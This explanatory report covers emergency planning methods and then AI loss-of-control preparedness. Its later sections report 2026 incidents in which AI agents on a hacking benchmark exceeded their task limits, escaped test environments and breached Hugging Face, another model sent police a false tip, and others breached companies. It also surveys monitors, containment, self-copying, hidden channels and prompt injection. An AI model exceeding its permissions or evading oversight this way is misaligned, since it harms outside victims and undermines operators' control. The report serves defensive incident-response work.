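Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls fixing an unreliable car before an important dinner a shaping action and arranging to borrow a neighbor's car a hedging action.

Suppose a river town plans to move 3,000 people from a low-lying district when a flood threatens. Buses will take them across a bridge to a school on higher ground, and a gauge upstream should give 12 hours' warning. The town and the figures in the table are invented.

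| Load-bearing assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge gives 12 hours' warning | The gauge stops reporting, or 50 mm of rain falls downstream of it in three hours | Install a second gauge closer to town | Mark a walking route to a nearby hill |
| The bridge stays open | The water is within one meter of the deck | Clear debris from around the piers each autumn | Equip a second shelter on the near side |
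| Enough drivers come to work | Fewer than 20 of the 30 drivers have confirmed an hour after the call | Promise to move drivers' families first | Arrange for drivers from a neighboring town |

If the river rises to within a meter of the bridge, the coordinator stops sending buses across and opens the second shelter. The buses, the drivers and the list of residents who need help are as useful as before. The signpost shows which part of the plan has failed, so the coordinator can change that part without abandoning the rest.

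The same method would have been useful for the British influenza strategy. One of its load-bearing assumptions was that the stockpiled antivirals would work, and a pandemic virus other than influenza was an obvious signpost that they might not. Scientists had published the genome of the new coronavirus by mid-January 2020, more than two months before lockdown.

Dewar and colleagues say signposts should be unambiguous and hard for an opponent to fake, but they are not always so clear. Army planners considered a future in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and could not find one event that would prove it had happened. A single peacekeeping mission would be weak evidence, so someone would have to judge how many were enough.

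The method also works only if planners think of the right assumptions. In the 1980s, the Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That changed because the Soviet threat disappeared, which Dewar and colleagues say planners would not have considered the most plausible cause. They therefore advise against shortening the list of vulnerable assumptions too early. Dewar recommends showing the list to outsiders, who may add an assumption so obvious that nobody wrote it down.

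There is little evidence that the method leads to better outcomes. Dewar and colleagues say that no short-term test could prove the value of a planning method, and judge this one mainly by whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, because planners may like a method that makes them feel thorough. Even so, listing assumptions takes little effort, and responders can then check them.

### Licenses to depart from the rules

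A signpost is of little use if the person who sees it must wait for permission from someone who cannot be reached. Planners can avoid this with a *pre-authorized action*, a step that a named person may take at once because someone with authority approved it before the crisis. For example, a sailor on a carrier deck has the right to stop flights. Two American regulations go further and allow actions that nobody specified in advance.

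Two federal rules address who may leave the plan, one for pilots and one for nuclear plants. The pilot rule is section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 91.3), *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, which is available in the eCFR, the government's online text of the code. The nuclear rule is in sections 50.54(x) and (y) of Title 10, and its reporting duties are in separate sections.

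| | Pilots | Nuclear operators |
|---|---|---|
| Who may decide | The pilot in command | The plant's licensee, but a licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the action first |
| Condition | An emergency in flight that requires immediate action | An emergency in which action is needed immediately to protect public health and safety, and no action within the license that would protect people adequately is immediately apparent |
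| Permitted departure | From any rule in that part of the regulations, as far as the emergency requires | Reasonable action that departs from a license condition or technical specification |
| Report afterwards | A written report if the Federal Aviation Administration asks for one | A call to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as soon as practical and within an hour, then a written report within 60 days |

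A pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must also tell controllers as soon as possible and get a new clearance, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015). Controllers need to know so they can keep other planes out of the way. The early call from a nuclear plant similarly lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) know that the plant is no longer operating as its license describes. The NRC's *Reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000) reduced the reporting of events with little safety significance, but plants still have to report these departures.

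Both regulations leave the decision to a qualified person who is close to the problem. The nuclear one is stricter because operators must first consider whether they can protect the public without breaking a rule. It also does not cover every inconvenient limit, but a plant that expects to break one briefly, without an emergency, can ask for leniency under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion*. The boundaries have not always been clear, since the Commission's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) proposed to explain them again more than 20 years after the rule came in.

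Responders who lack permission to depart from orders may do so anyway, but then they have a reason to hide it. During the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, was ordered to stop pumping seawater into a reactor. He privately told his staff to continue, then announced over a video link that he was stopping. Most people now think he was right to keep cooling the reactor, but his superiors were misinformed about what was happening at the plant. If he had been allowed to depart from orders as long as he reported it, he could have kept pumping openly.

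Such a broad license would be harder to justify for a government minister. A pilot who leaves the plan affects one flight and those near it, usually only until the plane lands, while an order to close schools affects millions of people and may last for months. Ministers can usually spare a few hours to consult colleagues, so the case for letting one person act alone is weaker. Britain's draft laws for a future pandemic keep Parliament involved in the decision.

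### Exercises that break the plan

People who have only practiced following the plan are unlikely to use a license or a signpost well. Mendonça and Fiedrich (2004) argue that training people for situations without a plan is fundamentally different from training them to carry one out. Exercise organizers can therefore disrupt a plan on purpose. In the river town, they might wait until half the buses have crossed, then announce that the bridge has closed. They could record how long the coordinator takes to open the second shelter and whether the drivers already on the far side find out.

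Franco, Zumel and colleagues (2009) adapted a military team simulator to study how the Incident Command System, which American fire services use, performs in different kinds of disaster. Earlier work had suggested that the system may be ineffective when an emergency violates its assumptions. A simulator lets researchers choose which assumption to violate, so they can learn more about the cause of a failure than they could from a single real disaster.

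Sometimes a participant in an exercise breaks the plan without being asked to. During Exercise Cygnus in 2016, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives. He refused, partly because he did not think a health secretary was usually the right person to make such a decision. Officials then developed new protocols for making such decisions. Hallett calls this an excellent example of ministerial challenge, and thinks it helped that Hunt was not an expert. It was better to discover the problem in an exercise than in a real emergency.

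Exercise organizers may be reluctant to let a plan fail. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American war game, retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side could not intercept them, and sank 16 simulated warships in a surprise attack. Thousands of troops still had other operations to rehearse, so the organizers restored the fleet and restricted what Van Riper could do. He gave up his command in protest. But an exercise does not test a plan if the organizers won't let the plan fail. They could avoid this conflict between rehearsal and testing by first holding a smaller exercise with the sole aim of making the plan fail.

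### Red teams

Van Riper led what military planners call a *red team*, a group whose job is to challenge a plan or play the opponent. In her first report on the pandemic, Hallett recommended that all four UK governments use red teams from outside government and the civil service. She hoped they would counter *groupthink*, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way.

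Hallett partly blamed groupthink for the belief that preparing for influenza would be enough. She argued that outsiders would be less attached to accepted views and less afraid of damaging their careers. They could test the evidence, look for ways the plan might fail and suggest alternatives.

Most witnesses who discussed groupthink at the inquiry agreed that it was a danger, but two rejected the idea that it had harmed British preparations: Jenny Harries, who then ran the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, an expert witness on public health institutions. Groupthink is also easier to identify after a consensus has failed. Hallett recognizes that a consensus is not bad in itself if people have discussed it properly and can still challenge it.

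A red team also needs officials who are required to respond to its criticisms. As the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport repeatedly warned about the national risk assessment, but his warnings changed little. Officials could ignore a red team too, unless ministers required a written reply to each criticism.

A red team could do most of its work before a crisis, by challenging the plan's assumptions and signposts. Christopher Whitty told the inquiry that it would be unhelpful to give ministers several competing scientific opinions "in the heat of an emergency" and expect them to choose. Hallett accepted that this might be true during a crisis, but wanted ministers to hear the disagreements beforehand, when they had time to question them.

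In its January 2025 response to the Covid Inquiry, the UK Government agreed that red teams were effective, and promised to strengthen its central red-teaming capability and tell departments when it expected them to use a red team. It had already trained more than 680 civil servants in red teaming and avoiding groupthink, and planned to include a red team in that year's pandemic exercise. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* points out that the response did not mention bringing in red teams from outside. Civil servants know where a plan is likely to be weak, but they may have to criticize people who influence their careers. A team of civil servants and outsiders might be a reasonable compromise. Neither the inquiry nor the government offered a controlled test of which kind of team works best.

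### When departures become a habit or an excuse

People who are allowed to break rules in an emergency may start to see emergencies where there are none. They may also come to think a procedure is unnecessary after departing from it several times without harm. Orasanu and Martin describe a similar effect in research on midair collisions, which tend to involve experienced pilots. The researcher concluded that after many flights without an incident, these pilots had become less sensitive to the danger and stopped scanning the sky.

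The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance* in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but engineers and managers gradually accepted the damage because each shuttle returned safely. They accepted it through official reviews, so paperwork alone does not prevent the problem.

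The American licenses include some protection against misuse. They apply only in emergencies that require immediate action, so a crew cannot use them to save time on a routine job. The nuclear rule also requires a senior operator to approve the action beforehand, which makes it harder to invent a justification afterwards. In enforcement cases, pilots generally cannot use an emergency caused by their own carelessness as a defense.

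Reports are a weaker protection in aviation, because a pilot has to write one only if the FAA asks. The agency may never hear of departures that caused no trouble, so it cannot tell whether they are becoming common. Requiring a report after every departure would be better, provided that managers do not punish every departure they learn about. The British firefighters hid their pond rescue because they feared a reprimand.

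Withdrawing permission to depart from the plan would not end departures. Crews would still face emergencies that the rules do not fit, and would either obey a harmful rule or break it without telling anyone. A better safeguard is to review each departure, even if everything turned out well. The reviewer should ask what the person knew at the time, whether the situation met the conditions for departing, and whether a permitted action would have worked. If the same departure appears in several reports, managers need to either change the rule or explain to crews why it still matters.

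## What do plans for rogue AI assume, and how did the incidents of 2026 compare?

*Rogue AI* means an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it. Before 2026, the people who wrote plans for it had very few real cases to learn from, whereas nuclear engineers had Three Mile Island when they rewrote their procedures. Most planners prepared for one of two emergencies. Policy researchers prepared for a system so capable that regaining control would be a national or global problem, while cybersecurity officials prepared for an outsider attacking an AI system.

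In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An *agent* is an AI model set up to carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. No outsider had hijacked these agents, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. Neither kind of plan fit the incident well, although parts of both applied.

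### Plans for a catastrophe

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, is one of the earlier proposals. It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Its warning signs are deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without help, so it mainly concerns AI that evades the people watching it.

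In July 2025, when RAND published the report, detection depended on developers, who tested models before release and monitored them afterwards. Somani and colleagues thought this reliance on developers was a weakness, because outsiders checked little of the work and a model might behave differently in a test than in real use. They also found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They wanted developers to write escalation procedures, rehearse them, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Most of that advice would be useful whatever had made the system misbehave.

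*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) comes from Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI models. It distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The paper plots 12 scenarios from the literature to show where the boundaries might lie, using economic impact as a stand-in for severity and persistence.

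The playbook concentrates on what people let a model do, because nobody yet understands well which of a model's abilities or tendencies lead to loss of control. It covers whether the system will work somewhere with high stakes, such as a power grid, the military or AI research itself. It also covers which tools and resources the system can reach and what permission it has to use them. For instance, an agent that only has to read a database should not be able to change it. Most of these measures are precautions, but Stix and colleagues also call for emergency response plans that are easy to put into action, which are closer to what people usually mean by a playbook.

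Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, openly make the same choice. Although their paper first circulated in November 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, they say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. They consider two emergencies: malicious people using AI to build weapons of mass destruction, and an AI evading its creators, gathering resources and copying itself. They expect an AI catastrophe to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

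Their remedy is the *frontier safety policy*, in which a developer commits in advance to particular safety measures if tests show that a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. This gives planners a trigger, but the trigger depends on what a model could do, so the policy may not take effect when a model below the threshold starts misbehaving. Zhang and colleagues place such policies in prevention and monitoring, the first two of the four phases of China's emergency system. Chinese guidelines issued in September 2025 cover all four phases for generative AI services, including response and recovery, and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

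Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, says much more about what to do once control is lost. He limits "loss of control" to cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and plans a response only for the extremely costly cases. Responders would begin with *containment*, cutting the system off from the data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity it needs to keep running. They would have to neutralize the threat before restoring any of these, since dormant copies might otherwise start up again.

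If an AI is deliberately undermining human control, Gruetzemacher recommends measures that officials authorize and escalate step by step, because the system will adapt to what they do. If people lose control by accident, for example when many AI systems interact faster than people can follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Each approach has three levels, the lowest of which isolates particular systems. At the highest level of the response to a hostile AI, governments would shut down critical infrastructure and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an existential disaster.

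Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, arguing that a response should still work when they work badly. But the plan's first decision is whether the AI is hostile, which is hard to make when detection and verification work badly. Event-based procedures in nuclear plants had the same weakness, because operators had to identify the event before they could choose a procedure.

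### Plans for an attack on the AI

Cybersecurity planners began by treating AI as another system to defend. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first AI tabletop exercise, a discussion of how participants would respond to an imagined incident, at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 experts from government and industry took part. According to SecurityWeek, the exercise covered incidents that endanger the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of an AI system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of the information on them. This is the standard definition of a cybersecurity incident, with the AI as the computer under attack.

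CISA then published a playbook to help AI developers and users voluntarily share information about incidents. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a presentation for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that the playbook uses a working definition in which the AI is the "victim or target". NIST writes technical standards for the US government, and SP 800-61 is its main guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. Nelson also lists other roles for AI, such as helping an attacker write more convincing phishing messages.

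Industry plans had a similar emphasis. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), published in March, includes sample playbooks for poisoned training data and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker slips instructions into material that an AI reads. The program for a NIST workshop on May 14, 2026 (NIST, 2026) lists a talk by an Amazon Web Services manager on how each phase of incident response needs rethinking when the "asset under attack" is a model or an agent.

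Some officials had noticed the gap. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warned that existing frameworks did not adequately address "uncontrollable abnormal behavior" by AI systems, and that organizations might respond by shutting down far more than they needed to. Guidance on agents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) listed misaligned goals and deceptive behavior among the risks. But recognizing that agents might misbehave without an attacker did not mean that organizations had rehearsed a response. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports, citing the company's later investigation, that the behavior that led to the Hugging Face breach was emerging in OpenAI's research environment during the month of the NIST workshop.

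### How Hugging Face responded without knowing the source

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, the company said that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous AI system had carried it out from start to finish. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that give access to a system. Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners or customers, and promised to contact any who were affected.

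Much of Hugging Face's response used methods that it already had. SecurityBrief UK describes a monitoring system in which a language model separates important signals from routine activity in security data. Matching several of those signals revealed the break-in. The company then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, so that investigators could reconstruct the timeline, find which credentials the intruder had touched and tell real damage from decoys.

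The investigators first turned to leading commercial AI models, but safety guardrails meant to keep the models from helping attackers blocked requests to analyze malware and the incident, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The investigators then switched to GLM, a Chinese model whose developer lets others download and run it. The switch was a small adaptive improvisation, since they kept their method and changed the model, but it worked only because another model was available.

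Hugging Face did all this without knowing whose AI was involved. When it disclosed the attack, it could not say which model the attackers had used, or whether it was a commercial service or an unrestricted model that anyone could download, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. It had treated the incident as an intrusion, and an ordinary cybersecurity response fit reasonably well, because revoking a stolen credential shuts out whoever holds it, whether that is a criminal or another company's agent.

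### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack almost by accident. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pieced together the events from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. By his account, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials after an internal investigation, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realized that it was the source of the attack.

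OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13 and this realization to July 20, when the company moved to contain the agents. OpenAI told the public the next day in a notice on its website (OpenAI, 2026). It had brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, early in its response. It later asked METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, to separately assess how the models had behaved.

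Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI overlooked or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI also concluded in its technical report that guardrails it already used in its public products would have identified the agents' actions as unsafe. It made this judgment after the event, when it knew what to look for. If that judgment is right, the company had a suitable safeguard but had not applied it where the agents were working. OpenAI has since promised to centralize and strengthen its incident response, which suggests that responsibility had been scattered.

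The evidence for the earlier weeks comes mainly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood also wrote a report, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the start of the behavior in May or most of the warnings. An independent account of why nobody acted on those warnings would help other developers more than further detail about the attack.

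The evidence about what the agents were doing is somewhat better. OpenAI said they had no malicious intent and were trying to solve a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. The company had an interest in saying so, but the victim's investigation supported its account. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring, with some caution, what it could do. But an agent can ignore the limits on its work without wanting to harm anyone, and OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the actions as misaligned with the tasks the company had assigned.

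### The late notice to Australia

OpenAI notified Hugging Face about a week after the attack, when Hugging Face had already acted. It notified Australia 84 days after a breach involving the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance. The 84-day figure appears in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by the co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company.

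The commentary gives two more examples of delay. A model made by Anthropic, another AI developer, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip on July 18, and the error went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. The first interval ends with detection, the second with confirmation and the Australian one with a warning to the victim, but in each case the people affected could have gone for months without the developer's account of what had happened.

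Such a delay can destroy evidence. Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days, as the commentary points out, so a victim that learned of a breach on day 84 would have six days to save the earliest records. Unless it had spotted the activity itself, it would also have gone nearly three months without knowing to change its credentials.

Reporting laws do not necessarily solve this, because the reports mostly go to governments. California requires AI developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer could meet all these deadlines and still be slow to warn an agency on another continent. The deadlines also don't help much if the countdown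 starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

### Assumptions and events

The table compares what the earlier plans assumed with what happened at Hugging Face. The number of agents comes from METR's August 2026 report.

| | What the plans assumed | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | An outsider attacking an AI system, or a powerful AI escaping human control | A developer's own cybersecurity tests, in which agents exceeded the limits of their task |
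| Number of agents | Often a single system, though Gruetzemacher also considers groups of systems | About 1,200, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| First detector | Usually the developer, through tests and monitoring | Hugging Face, the victim |
| Affected party | The owner of the AI under attack, or the public on a very large scale | Hugging Face, other outside organizations and OpenAI's own research systems |
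| Time to attribution | Not specified by most plans, and outside Gruetzemacher's scope | About a week from the end of the attack |

The cybersecurity plans mostly prepared for the wrong threat and the catastrophe plans for the wrong scale, two problems that other emergency plans have also had. It still made sense to plan for a catastrophe, because one modest incident is little evidence of how bad a later one could be. But a response that begins only when regaining control is extremely costly would not have begun in July. British health officials had a similar gap between their plan for a few thousand infections and their plan for millions.

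The proposals were more accurate about weaknesses than about the incident itself. Somani and colleagues had warned that too much depended on developers' own monitoring, and that nobody had agreed when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Both problems appeared at OpenAI, where staff had warning signs for weeks. Stix and colleagues had listed AI research among high-stakes settings, and OpenAI's agents were working in a research environment with reduced safeguards.

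Gruetzemacher's division between hostile and accidental loss of control is harder to apply. The agents deliberately got around controls, as a hostile system would. But they were working on a test OpenAI had set, and the way they began working together resembles his example of AI systems that start to coordinate without anyone intending it. He accepts that the categories can overlap. The distinction hardly matters at the lowest level of severity, because responders would isolate the agents in either case. At the highest level, misclassifying the incident could lead a government to cut power to millions of people when a circuit breaker would have been enough.

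The most important difference is probably who detected the problem first, but it would be rash to assume that victims will usually notice. Hugging Face is an AI company with an AI-assisted monitoring system and staff who could interpret what it found. A police department that receives a plausible false tip has no comparable way to discover that an AI wrote it.

### Ten practices in five stages

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued a document much closer to what had happened, which the NSA lists as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order requires US agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The term does not imply that the systems are more intelligent than people.

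*When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a National Law Review analysis by a lawyer on a task force of NIST's AI consortium, details ten voluntary practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls<br>2. Prepare the organization and its staff | Give agents only the access they need, and connect them only to approved network addresses; hold drills and assess risks before each run |
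| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and protect the monitors | Place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Collect and keep evidence<br>6. Stop the unwanted activity | Save the model and time-stamped records; shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Confirm that containment works before restarting | Rebuild from copies known to be sound, then replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
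| Report | 8. Work with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information with the public | Warn outside organizations, even if they were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts |

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a training run or test begins or resumes. Operators don't need permission to stop an agent, because the practices call for automatic shutdown of the activity concerned, which is approved in advance. Operators should also have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, so that they can act when they lose a reading, without first learning what the agent has been doing.

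Several of the practices are specific to AI. Investigators should have people verify the key facts, and cross-check them with models from a different family than the one that misbehaved. If an incident happens during training, the recovery must not reward the behavior that caused it or teach the model to hide that behavior better. Unlike an ordinary computer restored from a backup, a model in training may learn from how its operators respond.

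### What counts as a control incident

The agencies call the emergency an *SI control incident*, in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit their task or keep people in charge. A near-miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. National Law Review distinguishes a control incident, where the AI is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, where a system or its information is the target. A single event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

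An action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. If a criminal hijacks an agent by prompt injection, or a hidden *backdoor* makes the model obey a secret signal, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed. The distinction is useful because, after a hijacking, investigators need to find the attacker and close the route the instructions came through. If nobody gave the instructions, they need to examine how the developer trained the model and what the task encouraged it to do.

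Responders may not know at first which of the two they are dealing with. In mid-July Hugging Face had evidence of an AI intruder but not of who, if anyone, had sent it. If its staff had needed to classify the incident then, an attack by an unknown adversary would have been a sensible guess. OpenAI could find out more easily because it had records of its agents' instructions, but it first had to connect those agents with the break-in. An operator can stop an agent before establishing why it misbehaved, so classifying the incident need not delay the urgent work. The classification matters more later, when the organization decides which reports to file and what to repair.

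NIST plans to deal with the excluded cases elsewhere. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST's report on the May workshop, Internal Report 8621, sets out a revision of SP 800-61 in which Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The practices for training and evaluation form a separate document. Responders facing a mixture of these could end up consulting all three.

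More than 400 people took part in the workshop. They warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can respond, and that ordinary security monitoring can miss a change in a model's behavior. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can reach many connected services. Investigators may also struggle to reproduce an incident, because the same model can respond differently under similar conditions. Participants wanted clearer contract terms on when suppliers must notify customers. These were participants' opinions, not test findings, but the attack on Hugging Face two months later illustrated several of them.

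### Developers and outside victims

The TechRadar commentary praises the practices as the first joint government attempt to bring this discipline to a new kind of failure, but argues that they leave out the organizations that agents harm. Its author says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorized actions by agents between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. He has counted more than 80 incidents himself. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the document's main audience.

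He also objects that the monitoring advice covers the model, the software that runs it, the host computer and the network, but omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. Under a related recommended practice, a developer revokes the credentials it controls, so a victim still has to find and cancel any access the agent obtained on the victim's side. His suggestions for potential victims include keeping logs longer and storing them where no agent can alter them. His company sells security services to businesses like these, and he does not explain how he made his tally, but his complaint about the audience does not depend on the exact number.

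The agencies can reply that they chose this scope deliberately. The guidance's title refers to training and evaluation, and The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying that the guidance is meant particularly for advanced agents "with reduced safeguards or other high-risk, non-public systems". Developers can prevent harm to outsiders at its source, whereas a possible victim might have to prepare for agents from every developer. NIST has said later phases may extend to more agentic systems, and the guidance says companies using such agents might apply its practices too.

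Practice 8 tells developers to warn outside victims and share evidence with their responders. But National Law Review's account mentions no deadline for the warning, and without one, taking 84 days to warn a victim would be hard to call a violation of a voluntary practice. A bill in the US Senate would require security incidents to be reported within 72 hours, but only by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. If courts or insurers use them that way, a vague duty to notify could gain some force.

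### Are they preparing for the last incident?

Like British planners after the swine flu pandemic of 2009, the US agencies may have corrected mainly for the last surprise. Their guidance concentrates on agents in training and evaluation, as OpenAI's were, and on the network restrictions and hidden communication channels that mattered in July. In the seventh practice, the agencies suggest replaying an incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. This is a sensible minimum, but a developer could pass the test and still be vulnerable to an agent that behaves differently.

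The history of the guidance weakens this criticism somewhat. In July 2025, a year before the breach, the White House's AI Action Plan called for AI to become part of ordinary incident response. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented that instruction at the May workshop in *AI Incident Management*. The practices also tell operators to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their controls, but don't predict which mistakes. Their examples of control incidents include moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders and making payments without authorization. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would fit that list, though it involved no break-in.

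Some of the other 2026 cases are harder to classify under the definition. Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to failures in its test software and operations. Because of a misunderstanding with a partner, test machines were connected to the live internet while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A model in that position might attack a real company while following its instructions as it understood them. The agencies could count this as a control incident, because their examples include weaknesses caused by human error and their definition covers implicit as well as explicit limits. A strict reader could reply that the action was instructed, but the victim would need the same warning in either case.

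More fundamentally, the plans assume that an operator can still shut the agents down. OpenAI could do so once it knew what had happened, but there may be no such operator for a model that strangers have downloaded and altered, or for one that has copied itself to computers its developer does not control. The agencies tell operators to pay particular attention to ways an agent could copy its model, which should make self-copying less likely. If it happened anyway, pausing similar agents and revoking the operator's own credentials would not affect the copy, and responders would have to rely on the much less developed proposals for regaining control.

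## What would keep a rogue-AI playbook useful against a different threat?

A developer that can still shut down its agents has most of what it needs for an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The next incident may involve a model that its developer cannot reach, or one that cannot be switched off because too many people rely on it. Planners cannot write a playbook for every possibility, but they can organize one around what responders must still be able to do, regardless of what the AI is doing or why.

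### Earlier designs that carry over

Procedures based on symptoms carry over best, because responders may not learn the cause of an AI's misbehavior until the very end. Stix and colleagues expect that loss of control could begin with *misalignment*, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or with a plain malfunction, which they think might still happen even if researchers solved the alignment problem. A responder who sees an agent changing files after an order to stop cannot tell which is the cause, and has to stop the agent in either case. The sample playbooks from the Coalition for Secure AI mostly start from a cause, such as poisoned training data, so staff have to diagnose the problem before they can choose a playbook.

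Planning around capabilities instead of scenarios also stays useful against a different threat, if the capabilities are concrete enough. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, sorts AI preparedness into situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. Those headings help a government decide what to build, but a night-shift engineer cannot act on "policy agility". The portable pumps at American nuclear plants are a better model for that engineer, because somebody bought them and stored them near where workers would need them. The equivalent for AI might be a second model from another developer, ready for investigators to use.

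Nuclear designers also knew what they were protecting, since a reactor has three physical barriers. AI has no agreed equivalent, but *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes a standard that could fill that role. Under this standard, accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain an AI's consequential actions outside its authorized scope, within the time the mission allows. If they can't, control has failed for that operation, and no proof that the AI intended to defy them is needed.

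### Five functions to preserve

The table turns that standard into five functions, each with a sign of failure that staff can observe without diagnosing the cause. Most of the individual measures come from published guidance, but organizing them this way is an untested inference from nuclear procedures.

| Function | Sign that it is failing | First response | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
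| Halt computation | An agent keeps acting after an order to stop, or its monitor goes silent | Cut off its tools and network, then its power if necessary | Published guidance |
| Revoke credentials | A cancelled key still works | Block the account at each service that accepts the key | Published proposals |
| Communicate over trusted channels | Staff cannot confirm by a second route who gave an order | Move to phones and accounts that the affected AI has never been able to use | Mostly inference |
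| Keep evidence | Logs stop, or disagree with the records of outside systems | Copy what remains to storage that no agent can alter | Published guidance |
| Run essential services without the affected AI | Staff cannot finish a vital task with the AI switched off | Use people, an older version or an unrelated system | Published as a principle; the signs and fallbacks are inference |

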